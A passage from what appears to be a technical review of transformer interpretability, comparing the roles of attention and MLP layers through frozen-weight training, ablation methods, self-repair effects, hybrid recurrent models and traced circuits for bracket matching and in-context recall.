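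The strings were probably not drawn that way, because a MixiT model with fewer heads scored only 81.68%, and a trained model is unlikely to do worse than always giving the same answer. But without knowing the share of balanced strings, we can't tell how much better 96% is than the score from always giving the same answer.

Zhong and Andreas documented their bracket test better. Two thirds of their strings start out balanced and the rest are random. A mutation step then leaves a quarter unchanged and swaps or flips brackets in the others. At least a sixth of the strings are therefore balanced, so always answering "unbalanced" would score at most 83%. They tested a two-layer model whose attention adds up all positions so far, and it scored 97.32% on this test but only 17.67% on the haystack task. The contrast between brackets and recall therefore doesn't depend on the undocumented test set.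 It also fits the theoretical bracket counter, which gives all positions equal weight.

The results for addition are less clear-cut. The model that adds up all positions scored 26.39% on reversed ten-digit addition, while MixiT reached 100% on ordinary ten-digit addition. A plain sum gives every digit the same weight, which makes it hard to recover each digit's position. MixiT weights each position differently in each head. The best MixiT model for addition had eight layers of 64 heads, or 512 random patterns. In a separate comparison at width 512, adding heads raised MixiT's accuracy from 34.70% to 91.87%.

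With that many mixtures available, the trained layers can learn to combine the ones they need. They can use the same mixtures for every sum because all the numbers have ten digits, so the units, tens and hundreds are always in the same places. In haystack inputs, by contrast, the position of the answer depends on which marker comes last. A fixed pattern might fail at addition too if the numbers varied in length, but the experiments did not include this case.

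### A frozen layer still computes

In 2024, Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings and unembedding of transformers, keeping the attention and MLP layers frozen at their random initial weights. At width 1,024, these models reached 100% accuracy on reversed addition, modular addition, bracket checking and a needle-in-a-haystack task. On the haystack task, the trained weights made up about 2.4% of the total. At width 16, the models scored 26.6% on reversed addition and 1.3% on modular addition, compared with 67.5% and 97.2% for fully trained models of that width.

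Attention and MLP layers still contribute to these skills when their weights are random and frozen. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings, which come before the frozen layers, accuracy was 100% on both the haystack task and addition. When they trained only the unembedding, which comes after those layers, accuracy was 17.7% on the haystack task and 27.3% on addition. A wide random layer contains many small computations, and the trained embeddings give it inputs that steer the model towards a useful one. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection.

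This only works for small computations. When random transformers of width 512 imitated other transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Performance also depends on depth. Dong and colleagues found that a random transformer's accuracy on addition fell from 100% with two layers to 23.53% with eight and 22.88% with 16. They think the vectors at different positions become too similar after many random attention layers. MixiT, whose attention patterns are scaled to prevent this, reached 100% at all three depths.

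If a model learns a task with a layer frozen, that layer does not need training for the task. The layer may still contribute to the solution, because the trained parts can adapt to whatever it computes.

A model may score the same with a layer frozen because ordinary training wouldn't have improved that layer, even if better training would. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) reports that freezing attention at random values barely changed the accuracy of classifiers trained from scratch, except on Pathfinder, a task about tracing paths in images. Freezing attention even raised accuracy on the image set CIFAR-10, whereas freezing the MLP layers as well usually lowered accuracy. But a short pretraining phase, even on the same data, could improve these classifiers, so the paper's explanation is that labels alone had taught the attention layers almost nothing.

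On algorithmic tasks too, comparing a frozen model with a fully trained one can reflect how easily each model trains rather than what the frozen weights are needed for. A standard transformer can compute anything that a frozen-QK model of the same size can, because training could leave the queries and keys at their initial values. Yet the standard model scored lower on both brackets and ten-digit addition. The fully trained model of width 1,024 that Zhong and Andreas tested on brackets also scored below its random counterpart, at 92.3%, which they attribute to poor training settings.

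### How much each component memorises

Freezing gives a different picture for stored associations. These are the results for all four models in the test of Dong and colleagues with 262,144 random pairings, each worth nine bits:

| Model | Trainable weights | Pairings memorised | Bits per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-MLP | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |
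| Frozen-QK | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 724,736 | 67% | 2.18 |

Dong and colleagues attribute the 1.13 bits to the frozen-QK model and the 2.25 bits to the frozen-MLP model in their text, but these labels are swapped. The frozen-MLP model has 394,880 trainable weights, which gives 9 × 262,144 × 0.19 / 394,880 = 1.13 bits.

Freezing the MLP layers reduces memorisation the most, but it also removes half of the trainable weights. Freezing the queries and keys removes only 66,048 weights, or 8%. Training those weights raises the share of memorised pairings from 69% to 100%, so the model stores about 731,000 more bits, or 11 bits per extra trainable weight. The standard model stores only roughly three bits per weight overall, so most of the gain must come from better use of the other weights. The same calculation for the MLP layers gives 4.8 bits per extra weight.

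Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers matter most for memorisation but work together with attention. These figures support the second claim at least as strongly as the first, but they are rough. The standard model memorised everything, so 2.98 is only a lower limit on what it could store. All the models also trained for 10,000 steps at the same learning rate, so the differences may partly reflect how fast they learn. Larger frozen-QK and MixiT models memorised every pairing.

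MixiT stores almost as much as frozen-QK, although it performs very poorly on the haystack task. In the storage task, the two tokens that identify a pairing are always in the same two positions, so attention can combine them without having to locate them.

### Why the two layer types learn different things

Freezing a component shows what a model can learn without training it, but not what that component would learn if it were trained. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, followed this learning in a recall task that also contains a simple pattern to learn. Each sequence has a trigger character. Half the time, the next character is an answer that stays the same within the sequence but changes between sequences. The other half, it is a noise token that is the same in all sequences.

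At the end of the sequence, where the trigger appears once more, the best prediction gives the answer and the noise a probability of 50% each. Predicting the noise requires only the last token, while predicting the answer requires recall. The two-layer model learned to predict the noise within very few steps and formed an induction head only later. In the finished model, the second attention layer attended to earlier occurrences of the answer and skipped the noise tokens. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP layer, the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.98, which shows that the tendency to predict noise was in that layer and that recall worked without it.

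Their explanation concerns the first steps of training. The MLP layer at the last position receives the trigger directly. Half of the targets are the noise token, while each possible answer is the target in less than 1% of sequences, so a single update links the trigger to the noise token. Attention initially averages over the whole sequence, so the trigger reaches its value matrix mixed with the other tokens.

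Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model. One update shifts the MLP layer towards predicting the noise token by an amount proportional to α, and the attention layer by an amount proportional to α/N, where α is the share of noise and N is the number of ordinary tokens. The number of sequences needed to learn the noise hardly grows with N for the MLP layer, but is proportional to N for attention. Once the MLP layer predicts the noise, the next update to the queries and keys shifts attention towards positions that follow the trigger, and more towards those holding the answer than those holding the noise.

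The proof covers only the start of training in a model with one attention layer, a linear feed-forward layer and orthogonal embeddings. It is relevant to localisation claims because the speed of learning determines which layer learns what, although either type of layer can learn the habit. When Chen and colleagues trained a model without MLP layers, the value matrix in attention learned both the noise and the answers. It kept the noise in a separate direction with a small singular value, so deleting that direction could restore clean recall when noise was rare.

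Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, learned in a similar order. Given sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", it predicted "the" from about step 10 and began to prefer the right name only after about step 2,000. The timing fits the theory, but it doesn't show which layers learned each prediction.

### Combining weights from two checkpoints

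Unlike partial transfer, weight swapping tests a finished model without further training. Nguyen and colleagues used it to restore some memory of forgotten strings. They combined MLP weights from just before the switch to new strings with attention weights that had trained on the new strings for another 40,000 steps.

This result indicates that the old MLP weights retain information about particular strings, and that attention layers trained on other strings still produce output that those MLP layers can use. It does not show whether the attention weights also store information about particular strings. Testing that would require the opposite hybrid, with old attention and new MLP weights, which Nguyen and colleagues do not report.

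*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes a stricter design for recalling random facts. The attention layer first learns to ignore distracting tokens in a practice task where every key is its own answer, and is then frozen. A separately trained MLP layer holding a new set of random facts is then added to the model. The attention layer cannot have stored these facts because it was never trained on them.

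Attention may hold a reusable way of presenting the strings, even if it doesn't hold the strings themselves. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues copied their model every 50 training steps, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP layers on strings it had never seen. Copies made later in training learned the new strings better, especially in large models. In models whose attention weights stayed at zero, later copies were hardly better than early ones.

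The later copies also inherited MLP layers that had been trained for longer, which could explain part of the improvement. The zero-attention models don't rule this out, because they had failed to learn their original strings and so had no useful MLP training to pass on. Freezing the attention weights while resetting the MLP layers to random values would separate the two effects. There is some independent evidence that attention contributes, since copies learned better when a simple classifier could more easily identify from the attention output which string the model was reading.

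The MLP layers limited how well the models memorised. The loss rose substantially when their inner width was smaller than that of the residual stream, but making them wider than the stream helped little. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of weights, at roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per weight. This is lower than the 2.98 bits of the standard model with random pairings, but the measures differ, because Nguyen and colleagues count a string as memorised at 90% accuracy and show the models some strings much more often than others.

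Most heads attend to a particular set of positions, whatever the current position is, and favour similar positions in different strings. These learned patterns look quite unlike those of induction heads. Memorising strings that always start at the same position apparently requires little searching, which may be why MixiT also memorises well even though its attention pattern doesn't depend on the input.

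## Removing attention or MLP layers from trained language models

Ablation needs only one version of a model, unlike weight swapping, which needs two. Researchers can therefore use it on trained language models with billions of parameters, which would be expensive to retrain with parts frozen. In these models, a small share of the attention heads is essential for in-context recall. Solving mathematical problems depends on both attention and MLP layers, in proportions that vary from block to block.

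### What takes the place of the removed output

An ablation experiment compares two runs of the same model on the same inputs. The first run is normal. In the second, the experimenter replaces the output of one component, such as an attention layer, with another value and lets the later layers compute as usual. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the difference the ablation loss gap:

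Δ = loss with the component's output replaced − loss of the intact model

Studies that use benchmarks report the drop in accuracy instead. Both numbers depend on what replaces the component's output. In this table, A(x) is the component's normal output on the input x.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Loss of everything the component adds, including any part that is the same for all inputs |
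| Mean | Average of A over many inputs | Loss of what varies between inputs |
| Resample | A(x′) for a random other input x′ | Loss of that variation, plus the effect of wrong information from x′ |
| Counterfactual | A(x′) for an input x′ matched to x | Loss of the information that distinguishes x from x′ |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | Loss of what varies between inputs, with as little other damage as possible |

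Suppose a component adds 11 to one entry of the residual stream when a bracket is open and 9 when none is, and both cases are equally common. Zero ablation removes this signal, but it also removes the average value of 10, which later layers have adapted to. Mean ablation always supplies 10, so it removes only the signal. Resampling supplies 11 or 9 at random, so later layers receive the wrong signal half the time. The three methods can therefore give different scores for the same component.

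### Removing a whole block or one of its parts

Leaving out layer normalisation, a block turns its input x into its output z in two steps, with A for the attention layer and F for the MLP layer:

y = x + A(x)
z = y + F(y)

Zeroing both layers in a block gives z = x. A drop in performance then shows that the block matters, but not which of its layers does. Zeroing only the MLP layer gives z = x + A(x), and zeroing only the attention layer gives z = x + F(x). With attention zeroed, the MLP layer still runs, but its input lacks attention's output. Some of the damage from removing attention may therefore come from the MLP layer receiving unsuitable input.

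In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) mostly removed whole blocks, zeroing one at a time in the open-weight language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested four variants of each model: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's outputs, and one trained by reinforcement learning. The tests were school word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH500) and trivia questions answered from memory (TriviaQA).

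Removing block 23 from Qwen, or block 15 or 18 from Llama, lowered mathematics accuracy the most, by 60% to 80%. The largest drops on trivia were 10% to 30%. The same blocks mattered in all four variants, so further training had not moved whatever those blocks contribute.

The contrast with trivia may arise partly because mathematics answers take more steps. Suppose that removing a block lowers a model's chance of getting any single step right from 99% to 80%. Accuracy on a one-step trivia question would fall by 19 points. On a five-step mathematics problem, it would fall from 95% to 33%, a loss of 62 points. In this invented example, the same damage would make the block look critical in the mathematics test and minor in the trivia test.

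The published sample answers also suggest that these blocks support a narrower skill than mathematical reasoning. One question asks how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without block 23, the Qwen base model correctly found a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and chose to divide 120 by 0.4, but got 2,400 instead of 300. Without block 15, the Llama base model correctly set up 20/8 but got 4 instead of 2.5. Both models planned sensibly but failed at division. If this pattern is common, the blocks matter more for calculating than for working out what to calculate, but two examples are too few to establish that.

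Nepal and colleagues also removed attention and MLP layers separately from the instruction-tuned models:

| Block | Without attention | Without the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, block 23 | Clear drop | Clear drop |
| Llama, block 15 | Clear drop | Clear drop |
| Llama, block 18 | Little change | About as bad as removing the whole block |
| Qwen, block 1, and Llama, block 2 | Smaller effect | Complete failure |

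Llama's block 18 is the clearest evidence that part of a mathematical skill sits in an MLP layer, since the model hardly needs that block's attention layer. The early blocks are less informative because removing Qwen's block 1 or either of Llama's first two blocks leaves a model that cannot write coherent text, so its failure at mathematics doesn't show that those blocks have a specifically mathematical role.

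### A weak test of recall against reasoning

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues looked for separate sets of components responsible for factual recall and reasoning. They recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, and picked out the layers, heads and neurons that responded differently to the two kinds of question. They then zeroed or replaced the outputs of each set.

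| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall set | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning set | −3% | −14% |
| Random set of equal size | −2% | −2% |

Each removal damages one skill and largely spares the other, as expected if the two skills depend on separate mechanisms. Removing only one set would not rule out the possibility that the spared task is simply easier. But the evidence in the table is weak because each task has only 30 questions. A drop of 15% is four or five questions, and a change of 2% is less than one.

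The questions don't separate reasoning from recall well either. A sample reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The answer is in the question, so a model could find it by in-context recall. The matching recall question, about the capital of France, is also much shorter. Differences in activity between the two sets may therefore reflect question length or whether the input contains the answer.

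The results are also inconsistent about which layers support recall and which support reasoning. Fartale and colleagues write that early layers support recall and late layers support reasoning, but their cross-validated list of reasoning layers contains only 1, 2 and 18, and layer 25 appears among the recall layers. The abstract lists the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the experimental section describes only one Qwen model, and the conclusion leaves LLaMA and Mistral for future work. Because the interventions disabled layers, heads and neurons together, even a larger version of the experiment would not show whether reasoning depends on attention or MLP layers.

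### Attention heads for in-context recall

The evidence on in-context recall is better. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied recall partly through MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter, so it must both know the answer and find the letter next to it in the question.

Bick and colleagues removed blocks from the end of Llama-3.1-8B as long as its MMLU score held up, and then removed all but one attention head from each of the last two remaining blocks. The shortened model still scored 66.3%. Removing either of those two heads lowered the score to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

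The first head gathers the letter and text of each answer option into the line break that follows it. The second head aggregates this information by attending from the last position in the prompt to those line breaks, taking most from the one whose option fits the question. The pair resembles an induction head in that one head prepares information at each position and a later head selects among the positions.

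Scores on six tests of knowledge and common sense stayed at 39% when either head was removed, which Bick and colleagues take as a sign that the heads serve retrieval specifically. But two of these tests offer two options and the other four usually offer four, so guessing would average about 33%. The shortened model already scored close to that with both heads in place, so it had little knowledge to lose.

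A second experiment avoids this problem by using complete models. Bick and colleagues ranked attention heads by how much removing each one hurt a key-value task, in which the model reads a list of pairs such as "scallops:84" and returns the value for one key. They then removed the top heads together and tested the models on other benchmarks.

| Model | Heads removed | MMLU | GSM8K | Knowledge tests |
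|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 68.5 |
| | 10 | 61.9 | 21.7 | 67.1 |
| | 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 64.8 |
| Zamba2-7B | 0 | 65.1 | 60.5 | 70.6 |
| | 20 | 57.3 | 27.6 | 67.5 |
| | 50 | 37.7 | 7.5 | 67.0 |

Removing the twenty heads, about 2% of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the model's MMLU score by 30 points but its scores on the knowledge tests by fewer than four, so the damage was specific. The heads were chosen using a task that is not in the table, which makes a chance result less likely.

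The published list of the 50 most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B may belong to the smaller Llama model in the study. The list contains neither of the two heads from the first experiment, and every head on it has a number below 24. The smaller model has 24 heads per layer, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32. It is therefore unclear which heads the 8B results are about.

GSM8K scores also fell steeply, but this doesn't show that attention layers do the arithmetic. To solve a word problem, a model has to pick the right numbers out of the question and its own earlier steps. If it can't look them up, it will fail even if its MLP layers still calculate correctly. Llama's MLP layer in block 18 and the retrieval heads, each of which caused a drop when removed, could both contribute to the same solution.

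Bick and colleagues also compared removing whole blocks with removing only their attention layers. MMLU scores fell similarly in both cases, so they conclude that retrieval depends little on the MLP layers in those blocks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because once removing attention has reduced the score to chance level, also removing the MLP layers cannot lower it much further. Removing the MLP layers while keeping attention would test the conclusion directly.

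### Why separate drops need not add up

It is tempting to divide a skill between two components in proportion to the drops their removal causes. That works only if the components contribute independently. These invented scores show three possible cases:

| Invented case | Intact | Attention removed | MLP removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
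| Chain | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | +80 |
| Backup | 90 | 85 | 85 | 10 | −70 |

The interaction has the same form as in the transfer experiments: intact − attention removed − MLP removed + both removed. If the contributions are independent, the separate drops of 20 and 40 points add up to the joint drop of 60. In a chain, attention might fetch two digits that the MLP layer then adds. Removing either one loses all 80 points the model has to lose, so the separate drops sum to 160. In the backup case, either component can do the job alone, so the separate drops sum to only 10 points. An experimenter who never removed both at once would conclude that neither matters.

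The two heads in the shortened Llama model form a chain. Removing the gather head lowered performance by 42.0 points, removing the aggregate head lowered it by 40.7, and removing both lowered it by 40.8. The interaction, which is the sum of the two separate drops minus the joint drop, is +41.9 points. Both components are attention heads, so interactions can also occur within one layer type.

The complete Llama model depended less on the same two heads. On the key-value task with 20 pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Although this task differs from MMLU, the smaller losses suggest that other heads in the complete model perform some of the same functions. Removing a head from a shortened model can therefore exaggerate its importance in the original.

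### Hybrid models

Removing all the attention layers from an ordinary transformer reveals little about in-context recall, because the model is bound to fail without them. Hybrid models allow a more informative test because they combine attention with recurrent layers, which read the sequence in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary. These layers can still pass information between positions when attention is removed.

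Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention from three hybrid models (RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6). Without attention, all three scored 0% at finding a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which can help recurrent models, did not raise the scores.

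Removing all attention from Jamba lowered its average score on GLUE, a set of basic language-understanding tasks, by less than ten points, but lowered its MMLU score by about 42. Keeping the five most sharply focused of the 32 heads in each attention layer reduced the MMLU loss to six points. This fits Bick and colleagues' finding that MMLU relies heavily on retrieval.

Michalak and Abreu show that attention is necessary for retrieval. They also conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it, but they never removed those layers, which could be equally necessary as one step in a chain. They note that removing attention heads changes every activation after the first removed head, so the recurrent layers were working on altered input when they failed to retrieve.

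In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed attention and recurrent components in turn, but did not use a haystack task. Every block in Falcon-H1-0.5B has an attention path and a recurrent path side by side, and they removed one path and kept the MLP layer. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, six blocks use attention and 18 use a recurrent layer, and they removed whole blocks, including the MLP layers.

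| Model | Removed | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 | nothing | 56.8 | 40.0 | 51.2 | 5.6 |
| | attention | 22.8 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 17.7 |
| | recurrent paths | 22.4 | 3.0 | 26.5 | 295 |
| Qwen3.5 | nothing | 48.9 | 35.0 | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| | attention blocks | 21.4 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 625 |
| | recurrent blocks | 25.0 | 0.0 | 26.8 | 268,337 |

The Falcon rows allow a comparison of the layer types, but the Qwen rows don't, because one Qwen condition removes 18 MLP layers and the other removes six. In Falcon, removing the recurrent paths worsens perplexity and lowers scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, far more than the other removal does. Both removals reduce the model to guessing on MMLU, so that test can't distinguish their effects.

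Smaller removals are more informative. When Borobia and colleagues removed attention from only the middle third of Falcon's blocks, GSM8K accuracy fell from 40% to 0%. When they removed the recurrent paths from those blocks instead, it fell to 28%. MMLU accuracy was similar in both cases, at 44.1% and 45.4%. Attention in those blocks seems to matter particularly for word problems, although the GSM8K scores for partial removals come from only 50 questions.

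Random controls need care because one trial can dominate the average. In the same study, removing six random blocks from Qwen gave an average perplexity of 41,154 over five trials, compared with 625 for removing the six attention blocks. Borobia and colleagues warn that the random results vary widely. The trial that removed the first block reached 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. When the first block was kept, then, random removal did less harm on average than removing attention.

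Bick and colleagues ran a narrower ablation on Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six recurrent layers per attention layer. They disabled nine attention heads only at the last position, where the model produces its answer, and left all recurrent layers intact. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. Since the heads still worked at every other position, the drop suggests a failure in the final selection step rather than in attention generally.

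They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding attention to a model that had none. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a recurrent replacement for each attention layer separately and assembled the replacements into a new model. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to the original's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU. Restoring a single attention head in layer 17 raised MMLU to 44%, and restoring two raised it to 50%. These gains are stronger evidence than a drop after removal, because an arbitrary change to a model is much more likely to lower its score than to raise it. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) applies the idea to model design, using single-head ablations to find the heads that a hybrid should keep.

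Steering experiments, which add a vector to a component's output instead of removing the component, support the same conclusion. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), steering the attention layers had more influence than steering the recurrent layers in both hybrid models tested. This was true for questions about stored facts as well as questions about the context, so attention's influence in these models is not limited to in-context recall.

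### Later layers can compensate

A small drop after ablation does not prove that a component was unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model with seven billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the predicted token when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and the outputs of all later layers can change in response.

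McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. This was unexpected, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the same token's score. This compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

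MLP layers contributed to the recovery in a different way. In the intact model, some late MLP layers lower the score of the token that attention has just promoted. When the attention layer is removed, they lower it less, so the score recovers even though nothing has taken over the missing layer's work. The drop after removing attention therefore depends on how the MLP layers react as well as on what the attention layer contributed.

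*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's score when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose above its original level. A fixed correction, such as adding back 70%, would therefore not work.

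Layer normalisation alone may account for about 30% of the repair. Before the unembedding, it divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × direct effect of the head

This version assumes that the replacement output has no direct effect. In an invented example with an original score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% difference in scale hides almost two fifths of the head's direct effect, even though no other head or MLP layer has changed its output.

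One remedy is to measure a component's direct effect while holding the later layers at their original values. This stops those layers from compensating, but it also misses any contribution the component makes by supplying information to them. For example, a head that fetches two digits for an MLP layer to add might have almost no direct effect on the answer. Removing groups of components together can reveal backups, but the number of possible groups grows too quickly to test them all.

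### Replacements the model has never met

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Li and Janson note that replacing a component's output deletes information that later layers need and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing can occur when a resampled output makes the model treat its input as a different one, or when a zero creates a combination of values that never occurred in training, so later layers never learned to handle it.

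Optimal ablation tries to limit the second kind of harm. It replaces a component's output with a constant and searches for the constant that damages the model least. The search starts from the component's average output and uses gradient descent. A constant carries no information about the current input, so the deletion is still complete. A random replacement that ignores the input can't do better on average than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants.

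Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, using the same kind of task that Chen and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, in which the model has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 11% of the gap under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. For a typical component, optimal ablation therefore avoided about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

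Nepal and colleagues, Michalak and Abreu, and Borobia and colleagues all used zeros or an equivalent, so the large drops they found may overstate how much the removed parts contributed. Comparisons within a study are safer, but only if zeros are equally unnatural for the components compared. An MLP layer with a large constant output would look more important than an attention layer with a small one, even if both carried the same amount of information about the input.

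Optimal ablation assigns no importance to a component whose useful contribution is the same for every input, and later layers can still compensate for the ablated component. The experimenter also has to find a new constant for each component and task.

Patching between matched inputs is a more specific test than removal. Take the haystack input a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, with the answer 2, and a second input that is the same except that it ends in c, with the answer 3. If copying a head's output from the second run into the first changes the answer to 3, that output carries information about which marker to look up. A head that only links each value to its preceding marker does the same thing in both runs, so patching has no effect even though the model needs that head. Detecting it would require changing the pairs instead of the final marker.

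*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these replacements for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task. An error of zero would mean that the selected parts alone behave like the whole model. On the task about Mary and John in GPT-2, one common search method gave an error of 0.03 with matched inputs, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with a simplified form of optimal ablation.

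Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours matched inputs, because they also used matched inputs to measure the error. Their second test avoided this bias by using a model they had trained to use a known set of connections. In that test, the order was reversed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the same search scored 0.78 with mean ablation, 0.77 with optimal ablation and 0.73 with matched inputs.

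## Circuits traced for brackets, recall and addition

Ablating an attention layer can show that a model needs it, but not which tokens its heads read, what they copy or which later layer uses the result. To find out, researchers trace the circuit behind a skill. They patch or ablate one head or neuron at a time, often at a single position, then work out what each important part computes and in what order. With path patching, they change a component's output only where it enters one later component, which tests the connection between the two.

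Researchers use two other tools to read information from the model without changing it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the answer to a sum, from the residual stream at a given layer. The logit lens multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to show which next tokens that output directly promotes. Finally, researchers can check a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages and measuring how much of the skill remains.

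### Bracket matching without MLP layers

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found bracket-matching heads in a small language model trained on ordinary text. The model has two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. They ablated each head in turn, collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened most and sorted them by pattern. For one head in the second layer, 98% of these predictions were closing brackets, quotation marks or similar symbols. This head mostly attends to the matching opening symbol.

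This head depends on the first layer to process nested brackets. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of several first-layer heads with averages only in the bracket head's input. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on brackets without nesting. One of the first-layer heads had processed other word patterns earlier in training and began supporting the bracket head later.

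The theoretical solution for nested brackets uses MLP layers to make depths comparable, but a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers can still handle some nesting in real text. This experiment can't show how an ordinary transformer, which has both kinds of layer, would split the task between them.

### Counting brackets in weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models with both attention and MLP layers on Python code. They forced most weights to zero during training, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few connections and its role is easier to follow. For each of 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the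 right token. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

One task is to close a Python list with ] if it is flat and with ]] if it is nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding marks every opening bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to all tokens, so its output is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens.
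3. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query and signals ]] only if the average is high enough.

The last step relies on an attention sink, a fixed slot that absorbs attention when no token matches well. The softmax turns a gradual difference in scores into a nearly binary difference in attention. For example, if the sink has a score of 5 and there is only one other token, that token receives 5% of the attention when a flat list gives it a score of 2 and 95% when a nested list gives it a score of 8.

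The bracket counter from theory also averages over all positions, but it uses an MLP layer for the test, while the sparse model uses a second attention head. The sparse model's MLP layers may still contribute, because its circuit also includes 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels that the three steps leave out. These have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the parts that Gao and colleagues explain.

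The circuit's signal shrinks as the input gets longer, a weakness it shares with its theoretical counterpart. One opening bracket among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05, and two give 0.1. Two among 80 tokens give only 0.025, so a long nested list looks flatter than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model makes this mistake on long lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability. They could also fool the sparse model by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list.

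In the circuit for closing a string, an MLP layer acts before attention, which reverses the usual order. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and the sign of another's activation shows whether the mark is single or double. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

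These circuits are unusually tidy. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can understand the role of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, which is not true of ordinary models. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

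Some evidence suggests that ordinary models contain similar steps. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match the computations of an ordinary four-layer model, with linear maps between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and mapped the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

### Parentheses in ordinary language models

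*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ordinary language models, with 124 million to seven billion parameters, on finishing short lines of code with one to four closing parentheses. Each group of parentheses was a single token. All seven models were perfect when the line needed one or two parentheses. Most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored 0% with four.

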